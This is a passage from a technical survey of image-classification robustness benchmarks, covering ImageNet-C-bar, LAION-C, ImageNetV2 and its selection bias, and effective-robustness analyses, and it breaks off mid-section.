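$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

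Two corruptions are close if they change pixel values in similar ways, even if the programs that produce them are unrelated. For example, solarising a picture and adding impulse noise are different operations, but both insert bright pixels.

A training method uses many alterations, and a corruption also varies from image to image, so the next step is to compare two collections. The obvious approach is to take the distance between their averages. Mintun and colleagues showed why this fails by training networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. Suppose a share r of the altered training images has impulse noise and the rest have motion blur. If $\mu_I$ and $\mu_B$ are the average descriptions of the two corruptions, the distance between the training average and impulse noise is:

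$$\big\|\,r\mu_I+(1-r)\mu_B-\mu_I\,\big\| = (1-r)\,\|\mu_I-\mu_B\|$$

With 10% impulse noise in the mixture, this distance had already reached 90% of its maximum, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance therefore predicted performance poorly, since it was nearly as large for the 10% mixture as for training only on blur. Networks can learn a lot from rare examples, so whether training ever comes close to the corruption seems to matter more than how often it does.

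Minimal sample distance (MSD) follows from this. Draw a large sample A of alterations from the training method $p_a$, find the one closest to the average of the corruption $p_c$, and measure how far away it is:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a\in A}\big\|F(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[F(c)]\big\|$$

In the mixture experiment, a single example of impulse noise in the sample makes the MSD small. Both the MSD and the error stay small for nearly every mixture.

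Mintun and colleagues then tested the measure on CIFAR-10-C. They took nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colours, and treated each of the 512 possible subsets as a training method. For each method and corruption, they estimated the MSD from 100,000 sampled alterations and measured a trained network's error. They then calculated the rank correlation between MSD and error for each corruption, which is 1 if both put the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

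The correlation doesn't prove that closeness helps. A larger subset of operations is more likely to come close to a corruption, but it also provides more variety, which might help for other reasons. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore kept the number of alterations fixed. They sampled 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by how close they came to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on only the closest, only the farthest or a random selection. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations was enough to beat full AugMix, though only by about one percentage point, while networks trained on the farthest did about five points worse. Closeness therefore seems to matter, although a training method can include many irrelevant alterations without performing much worse.

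### Ten new corruptions at the same difficulty

If the gains on ImageNet-C come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns they found online, and gave each one ten severities at which people could still recognise the object.

They had to control for difficulty, because the most badly damaged images would tend to be farthest from everything else. They sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten of the 30 corruptions at five severities. A candidate qualified only if an ordinary network's average error on it was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. For each candidate, they calculated the average distance from its corruptions to the nearest one in ImageNet-C. They then ranked the corruptions by how much each contributed to that distance and kept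 the top ten. They chose this procedure before seeing how any of the augmentation methods scored, so they couldn't have picked corruptions because AugMix failed on them.

The result is ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. Four of its corruptions are blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise, which have textures unlike those in ImageNet-C. Two more overlay wave patterns, one in concentric rings. The other four are sparkles, inverse sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and a refraction effect that bends the image.

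### How much of each gain survives

The table compares a ResNet-50 given ordinary training with the same network trained using various augmentation methods. AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that an automatic search found to improve clean accuracy. Stylised training adds pictures repainted in other styles. Learned noise is generated by a second network trained to make it as harmful as possible. The last two columns, calculated from the published errors, show how many percentage points each method gains over ordinary training.

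| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
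| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Methods that use a broad range of alterations mostly keep more of their advantage, and every method still beats ordinary training on average. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a broad method is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption by chance.

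The remaining gains are concentrated in a few corruptions. About half of AugMix's advantage comes from blue noise, where it reduces the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may be inaccurate for it. Blue noise and the two wave patterns together account for about 85% of the advantage, both for AugMix and for its combination with DeepAugment. On inverse sparkles, even AugMix combined with DeepAugment reduces the error only from 76.7% to 74.3%. On brown noise, AugMix does slightly worse than ordinary training.

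With so few corruptions, one or two can also change the ranking. If ImageNet-C-bar had left out blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have lost nearly all their gains over ordinary training, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% compared with 57.4%.

The new corruptions aren't harder for every good network. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design, training procedure or more data. Three of them had lower error rates on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points higher. Some of the drop for the augmentation methods may still come from selection. Researchers develop and publish methods that do well on ImageNet-C, so those methods would probably do worse on a new set of corruptions even if the resemblance between augmentations and corruptions played no part.

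Mintun and colleagues recommend treating each training alteration as a training example and each corruption as a test example. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test examples, and its four extra development corruptions closely resemble them. To test whether a method works on unknown corruptions, a researcher therefore needs another set of dissimilar corruptions that weren't used to develop the method. This is good advice whether the drop comes from resemblance or from selection.

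### What web-trained models have already seen

One of those five networks had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so its lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 shrank only from 20.0 to 18.5 points. This could mean that web-scale training gives more general robustness than augmentation does, or that many Instagram pictures already contain sparkles, patterns and odd filters similar to the ImageNet-C-bar corruptions.

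In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar noisy, blurred, weather-affected and compressed pictures. They argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such collections, and that high scores on it may come from exposure to similar images. The mixture experiment by Mintun and colleagues makes this plausible, since even a small share of such images in training can be enough to raise scores.

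It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from exposure. The most direct test would be to remove the corrupted pictures from a web collection, train a model on the rest and compare it with one trained on the full collection. Exposure has also not made the strongest corruptions easy, perhaps because people rarely post such badly damaged pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images scores 15.0 at severity 1 and 63.1 at severity 5, where lower is better.

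Li and colleagues responded to the problem by designing six distortions that they thought too strange to occur often, even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a picture with a piece of another picture that has a similar average colour.
- Glitched slides random blocks of the picture sideways and shifts its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes.
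- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues also wanted to test people, who can't quickly choose among 1,000 classes, so they grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool. Random guessing would therefore be right 6.25% of the time. They selected 273 images per broad class, removing by hand any picture showing objects from two classes. Applying every distortion at every intensity gives 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models on the full set, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of it.

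### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

The search of LAION-400M is one of three kinds of evidence that Li and colleagues give for LAION-C being less familiar than ImageNet-C. Another is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A CLIP network describes every image as a list of numbers, and the program calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (how the numbers vary together) for each collection:

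$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The remaining evidence that LAION-C's corruptions are less familiar is that models find them harder. The models score similarly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but many of them do much worse on LAION-C, and their scores vary far more.

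The FID has the same weakness as the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues rejected. A web collection could be far from LAION-C overall and still contain enough photo mosaics, glitch art and sticker collages to prepare a model for them. A measure based on the nearest training examples, such as MSD, would better test whether the corruptions are unfamiliar.

LAION-C's difficulty is even weaker evidence that its corruptions are unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues designed it to be hard. They chose complex distortions after seeing that models handled simpler ones well, and they set the highest intensities so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if every model had seen such pictures before. Geometric Shapes, for example, hides about 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest, which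 is the main reason its images are difficult to recognise.

Web data cannot have prepared networks trained only on ImageNet for either benchmark. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports results for one such network, a ViT-B/16, which classifies 49.8% of images correctly on ImageNet-C at severity 5 but only 16.2% with the LAION-C distortions at severity 3. Exposure to web data therefore does not explain why LAION-C is much harder for this network.

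In the same experiments, test-time adaptation was less reliable on LAION-C. The best methods raised accuracy to 61.7% on ImageNet-C and 26.3% on LAION-C. TENT raised accuracy to 58.1% on ImageNet-C but cut it to below 1% on LAION-C, presumably because TENT makes a network more confident, which reinforces its mistakes when most of its predictions are already wrong.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. They took a large model pretrained on two billion LAION images and finetuned it on over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, compared with 99.8% on undistorted images before finetuning. Finetuning therefore recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy, which is stronger evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar than the low scores alone. But Li and colleagues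 acknowledge that the model may have learned tricks that only work for these distortions. Finetuning the same model on ImageNet-C's corruptions would be a useful comparison, because a much smaller gain there would support the claim that it had already learned to handle them.

Some images remain very hard to classify. At the highest intensity, the finetuned model reached 47.7% on Mosaic and only 14.3% on Stickers, though the paper's figures for Stickers differ slightly. Li and colleagues accept that both distortions may be too difficult at that level.

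LAION-C may also become familiar over time, because its images are public and developers keep scraping the web. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the images except for analysis.

### People and models on the same pictures

Li and colleagues tested 19 university students in a darkened booth. Each student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised beforehand with other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. Each student classified 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400 trials.

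The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score that any model listed individually in the paper achieved without training on the distortions.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) | Finetuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
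| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.4 |

The best model, a very large network called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human score was 55.2%, but it combines results from different people because each student saw only two distortions. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the human average of 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

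Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The models' large leads are all on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are within five points. People did better than every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

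Li and colleagues suspect that when most of the object is hidden, models rely on bits of background that remain visible. A few patches of blue water might be enough to suggest a fish. That could be useful in practice, but it would fail for a fish on a kitchen table, and it isn't quite the ability the test was meant to measure.

Training may also have prepared some of the best models for these corruptions. EVA was trained partly by masked image modelling, in which the model fills in hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its success with hidden objects, and their Stickers scores are consistent with that. Among the 16 vision models they list, the four trained this way score between 34.6% and 53.4% on Stickers, while none of the other 12 scores above 24.6%. But on Geometric Shapes, two of those four have the lowest scores of all, both under 12%. If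 masking does explain the Stickers results, it prepared those models much as shifted copies prepared AugMix networks for motion blur.

People and models also fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If each is right on 60% of pictures, they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures. The observed values reach only about 0.45, so a model that matches human accuracy on LAION-C may still fail on pictures that people find easy.

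### Do artificial distortions tell us anything about use?

One distortion in LAION-C covers a photograph with 1,000 stars and circles, which no camera would do. Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen problems. Their argument for making it so artificial is reasonable, since most realistic distortions are probably on the web already, but it holds only if models that cope with one strange distortion also tend to cope with others.

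The results only partly support it. BEiT-v2-L, which was trained without web-scale data, scores 52.4% on Mosaic, among the best results listed, but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. Across 40 models, the LAION-C and ImageNet-C rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Some of that similarity presumably comes from general ability, because larger and more accurate models tend to do well on both.

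Mosaic and Stickers may also change the correct label. GPT-4o classified a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly, explaining that many of the small pictures in it showed butterflies. This counts as an error because the question was about the main object, but someone searching a photo library for butterflies might want that answer.

Corruptions with familiar names can also be unrealistic. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measures how far artificially altered images are from the environmental conditions they are supposed to show. With DINOv3 as the feature extractor, four generative image models had average distances of 85 to 145, where lower is better. The widely used libraries imgaug and albumentations, which alter images by fixed rules as ImageNet-C does, had distances of 307 and 379.

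Mintun and colleagues suggest looking for artificial corruptions that are as close as possible to real ones. A good candidate in the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark is transverse chromatic aberration, which imitates the coloured fringes that some lenses produce. An ordinary network misclassified 42.9% of these images. AugMix cut the error to 19.2%, but Patch Gaussian raised it to 59.5%, even though it had lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 17.0%. For someone with a cheap lens, that result could matter more than the average. Mintun and colleagues expect gains on artificial corruptions to carry over to real photographs when the two look alike, which would fit the finding that AugMix and DeepAugment also help with real blurry pictures.

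## ImageNetV2: a second test set made by the same recipe

ImageNet-C and its successors alter existing photographs. A milder test is to collect new photographs in the same way as the old ones, since a classifier that really recognises objects should score about the same on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such a set, ImageNetV2, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to check for overfitting to the original test set. For almost a decade, researchers had compared networks on the same 50,000 validation images and kept the designs that scored best, so some of the apparent progress might have applied only to those images.

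### Collecting and matching the images

Recht and colleagues took candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the ImageNet team had used, and included only photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk grids of 48 candidates for one class and asked them to select every picture that contained the object, whatever else was in the scene. At least ten workers judged each grid. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. A high frequency usually means that the object is easy to identify, while a low frequency suggests that the picture is confusing or the label is wrong.

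A new set of only obvious pictures would be easier than the old one. The team therefore mixed original validation images into every grid, so that the same workers provided selection frequencies for old and new images. They then sampled ten new images per class to match the old distribution. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. The team also removed mislabelled pictures by hand. The final 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

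### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows seven of the models. PNASNet and NASNet are networks with layouts found by automatic search, and Fisher vectors are a method from before deep networks became standard.

| Model | Old set (%) | New set (%) | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
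| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

With 10,000 images, chance could shift a model's measured accuracy by only about one percentage point in either direction. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on ImageNetV2, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

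The ranking barely changed, though, and this counts against overfitting. If years of tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have suffered most, because their designers had the most earlier results to build on. Instead, the most accurate networks lost slightly less than the others. Across all the models, the new accuracy was roughly a linear function of the old:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

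Each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The team also made 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't exclude every kind of overfitting, since tuning might have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount. Their new set also can't reveal overfitting to ImageNet's labelling procedure, because they copied that procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* tests this second possibility with new labels for the original validation images, collected by a more robust method. Recent models' gains were "substantially smaller" on the new labels, so some of the progress may have come from overfitting to the original labelling procedure.

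### How the choice of images changes the score

If overfitting isn't the main cause, the new images must differ from the old ones in some way that lowers accuracy. Recht and colleagues made two more sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much the selection rule mattered. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the old set, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched version. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the old set.

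The labels were correct in all three versions, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks since AlexNet. On each version, models' scores were still linearly related to their scores on the original test set. Absolute accuracy therefore depends heavily on how strictly the builders chose the images, but the ranking of models hardly does.

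### Why matching noisy measurements made the set harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the errors don't cancel out when researchers use the estimates to choose images.

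Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the rigged coins, picks the fair ones that landed heads all ten times. The selected fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

The Flickr candidates are like the fair coins. The ImageNet team had already filtered the old images for quality, whereas the candidate pool contained many poor ones. Let s be an image's true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one. For an image measured at 0.75, the probability of each true value is:

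$$p(s \mid \hat{s}=0.75) \propto p(s)\;p(\hat{s}=0.75 \mid s)$$

The factor p(s) describes how common each true value is in the collection the image came from. Low values are common among the Flickr candidates, so a candidate measured at 0.75 probably scored above its true value by chance. An old ImageNet image with the same measurement is more likely to have a true value above 0.75. Matching on the measurements therefore pairs old images with new ones that are, on average, harder to identify.

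In a simple version of their model, the selection frequencies in the new set are a blend of ImageNet's distribution and the candidate pool's. With n workers per image, and with α and β describing the shape of the pool's distribution, the blend is:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With their example values of α = β = 2, ten workers would give a set that is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet-like share would rise to 91%.

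Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image and old and new images in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with good records, but the new images now had the lower average. The original data showed the same bias. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

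To correct for the bias, they estimated the accuracy that models would have on the new images if these had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}}=\int_0^1 P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct}\mid s)\;p_{\text{old}}(s)\,ds$$

Nobody can observe s directly, so the result depends on how it is estimated. Simply using the 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates and corrects bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced it to 4.6. An explicit statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. This last estimate relies on the most assumptions, but even the simplest one cuts the drop by about half.

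The true remainder may be even smaller. The old images have passed two rounds of human screening, years apart, and the new ones only one, which may give the old images an advantage that the correction does not remove. Some workers also select more images than others, regardless of what the images show, and the model does not account for this.

The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less accuracy on the new test set. A slope of 1 would still mean that gains on the old set carried over in full.

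### People on both sets

Engstrom and colleagues explain much of the drop, but it is still a failure of the models if people can still recognise the harder images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, a study that included all four members of the original team.

Three members of the study team first reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models and marked which were correct, so a picture of a desk with a keyboard on it could have two right answers. Five people then trained with a 400-page guide to the classes and labelled 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order. Their accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3% on the old images and from 91.1% to 96.7% on the new ones, and no one's accuracy differed by more than one percentage point between the sets. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the accuracy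 of the best network, which had trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

With samples of this size, chance could shift each person's gap by about two points, so the study can't rule out a small drop for people. The five participants were also not typical. All of them helped write the paper, and three had seen the test images before, although those three took a six-month break before training began. The two who had never seen the images did just as well on the new set.

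The new images may have taken people more effort. The typical labeller needed a minute or less for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones. That would fit the lower selection frequencies, because a crowd worker skimming 48 pictures may miss an object that a trained person finds. But even on the images that people labelled quickly, the best network's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the old set to 92.3% on the new one. Shankar and colleagues argue that the human results prove that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets. This is the best available reply to the reanalysis, because although selection frequency may explain which images are harder for the models, trained people can still label those images accurately.

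### Pictures with several right answers

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) blame much of the drop on scoring. They tested 315 models and found drops of 6 to 14 points when only one label counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the drops were 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. In their data, about 48% of the new images had several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones.

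However, the two sets of labels came from different relabelling projects. The new images' labels come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which gives 24% of the images more than two labels. If that project accepted extra labels more readily, models would get credit for more answers on the new set, and the drop would shrink artificially. Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite estimates by Shankar and colleagues of 30.0% for the old set and 34.4% for the new one, a much smaller difference. Shankar and colleagues reviewed both sets in the same way and still found drops of 5 to 8 points, so multiple labels probably explain part of the original drop but not nearly all.

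### A straight line on a stretched scale

The drop in accuracy is useful because it is regular, whatever its cause. If a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy on shifted data, any model that beats the prediction must have some robustness that its ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong relationships of this kind for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. They held across network designs, training settings, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

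Plain percentages don't suit such a line very well, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The formula above predicts a negative score on the new set for any model below 18% on the old one. It also gives Fisher vectors 18.8% when they really scored 24.1%. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The logit transform stretches the scale near both ends. Going from 90% to 93% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%, which makes sense because errors become scarcer as accuracy rises. A logit line drawn through only AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 26% for Fisher vectors, which is closer to their actual accuracy.

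Recht and colleagues use a very similar scale, the probit, and offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is:

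$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Undoing Φ turns a classifier's accuracy into a linear function of its skill. Because this holds for both test sets, accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other on this scale. A harder test set shifts the line down, and a wider spread of difficulty makes it flatter. Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, but it shows that the line requires one number per classifier to be enough to describe its ability on both sets.

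### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line to define effective robustness in their comparison of 204 models. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

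Take the two hypothetical models from the first section, one scoring 80% on the ordinary set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other 90% and 76%. Suppose that the logit line through AlexNet and PNASNet is the baseline. It predicts 68.6% for the first model and 82.0% for the second, so their effective robustness is:

$$75-68.6=+6.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 76-82.0=-6.0$$

The second model does worse on the shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would lead anyone to expect.

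These figures depend on the choice of scale. The most accurate network that Taori and colleagues tested scored 88.3% on ImageNet and had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. The same network would be about 3 points above the plain-percentage line that Recht and colleagues fitted to models scoring no higher than 83%.

A training method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that uses the method with the same model f without it:

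$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose a special training method turned the 90%/76% model into the 80%/75% one. Effective robustness would rise by more than 12 points, but relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1, and the original model would be more accurate on both kinds of data. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

### ObjectNet and the opposite way of collecting images

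Recht and colleagues tried to change nothing and couldn't say afterwards which properties of the new images made them harder. They suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as candidates. ObjectNet, another test set from 2019, deliberately changes known properties of the images. Its makers asked people to photograph objects at home in specified poses and against specified backgrounds. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright and in a room where chairs belong, and a classifier can learn to rely on those clues. A photograph of a chair lying on its side on a bed removes them.

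Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, so Taori and colleagues had to recompute each model's ordinary accuracy on those classes before comparing it with its accuracy on ObjectNet. They also cite a critic who found possible problems with ObjectNet's labels, though a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

ObjectNet deliberately changes the pose and background of objects, but the ranking of standard models mostly stays the same. On the logit scale, these models' accuracy on ObjectNet is still close to a linear function of their ordinary accuracy, which explains 95% of the variation, compared with nearly 100% for ImageNetV2.

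### Where the line bends or reverses

Whether models' scores fall on a line depends on how the test set's builders choose the images. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the results at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that accuracy score near the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Much of the difficulty was therefore specific to ResNet-50 and similar or weaker networks, and a low score on such a set does little to predict how later models will do.

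Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. They suggest that the strength of the relation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how much the features vary and which ones vary together). Two models with the same ordinary accuracy may rely on different features, and a shift that disturbs only some of those features will hurt one model more. This would also fit the DINOv3 comparison on ImageNet-C, where SigLIP 2 was more accurate on clean images but much worse on corrupted ones.

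The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data and nuisance features (properties of the input that don't help determine the right label) can be enough to cause this. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to fit wrong labels can do so by using irrelevant details of the input, which may be harmless on familiar data but misleading elsewhere. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect, because models tend to rely on an easy clue instead of the more complex features that define the class.

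ImageNet's labels are noisy, yet scores on ImageNetV2 follow the line almost perfectly, probably because photographs collected by the same recipe contain much the same irrelevant details and shortcuts. ImageNetV2 is therefore of limited use for choosing between standard models, since their ordinary accuracy already predicts the result. A hospital with noisy training labels and a new scanner has less reason to trust ordinary accuracy as a predictor, and would do better to compare the candidate models directly on labelled images from the new scanner.

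## ImageNet-R and the 204-model comparison: from simulated corruptions to real images

With effective robustness, researchers could test whether training that helps on simulated corruptions also helps on unaltered photographs. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts is "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of that work with four new test sets and reached the opposite conclusion, calling their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

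### 204 models in 213 settings

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings, which produced about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 standard networks, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust (for example, through augmentation or adversarial training) and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The synthetic settings covered 38 corruptions, several adversarial attacks and a repainted version of ImageNet.

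Three of the seven natural tests, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, consist of photographs. The other four come from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each collection, one test uses single frames, and the other uses groups of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to people and counts the classifier's worst answer in each group.

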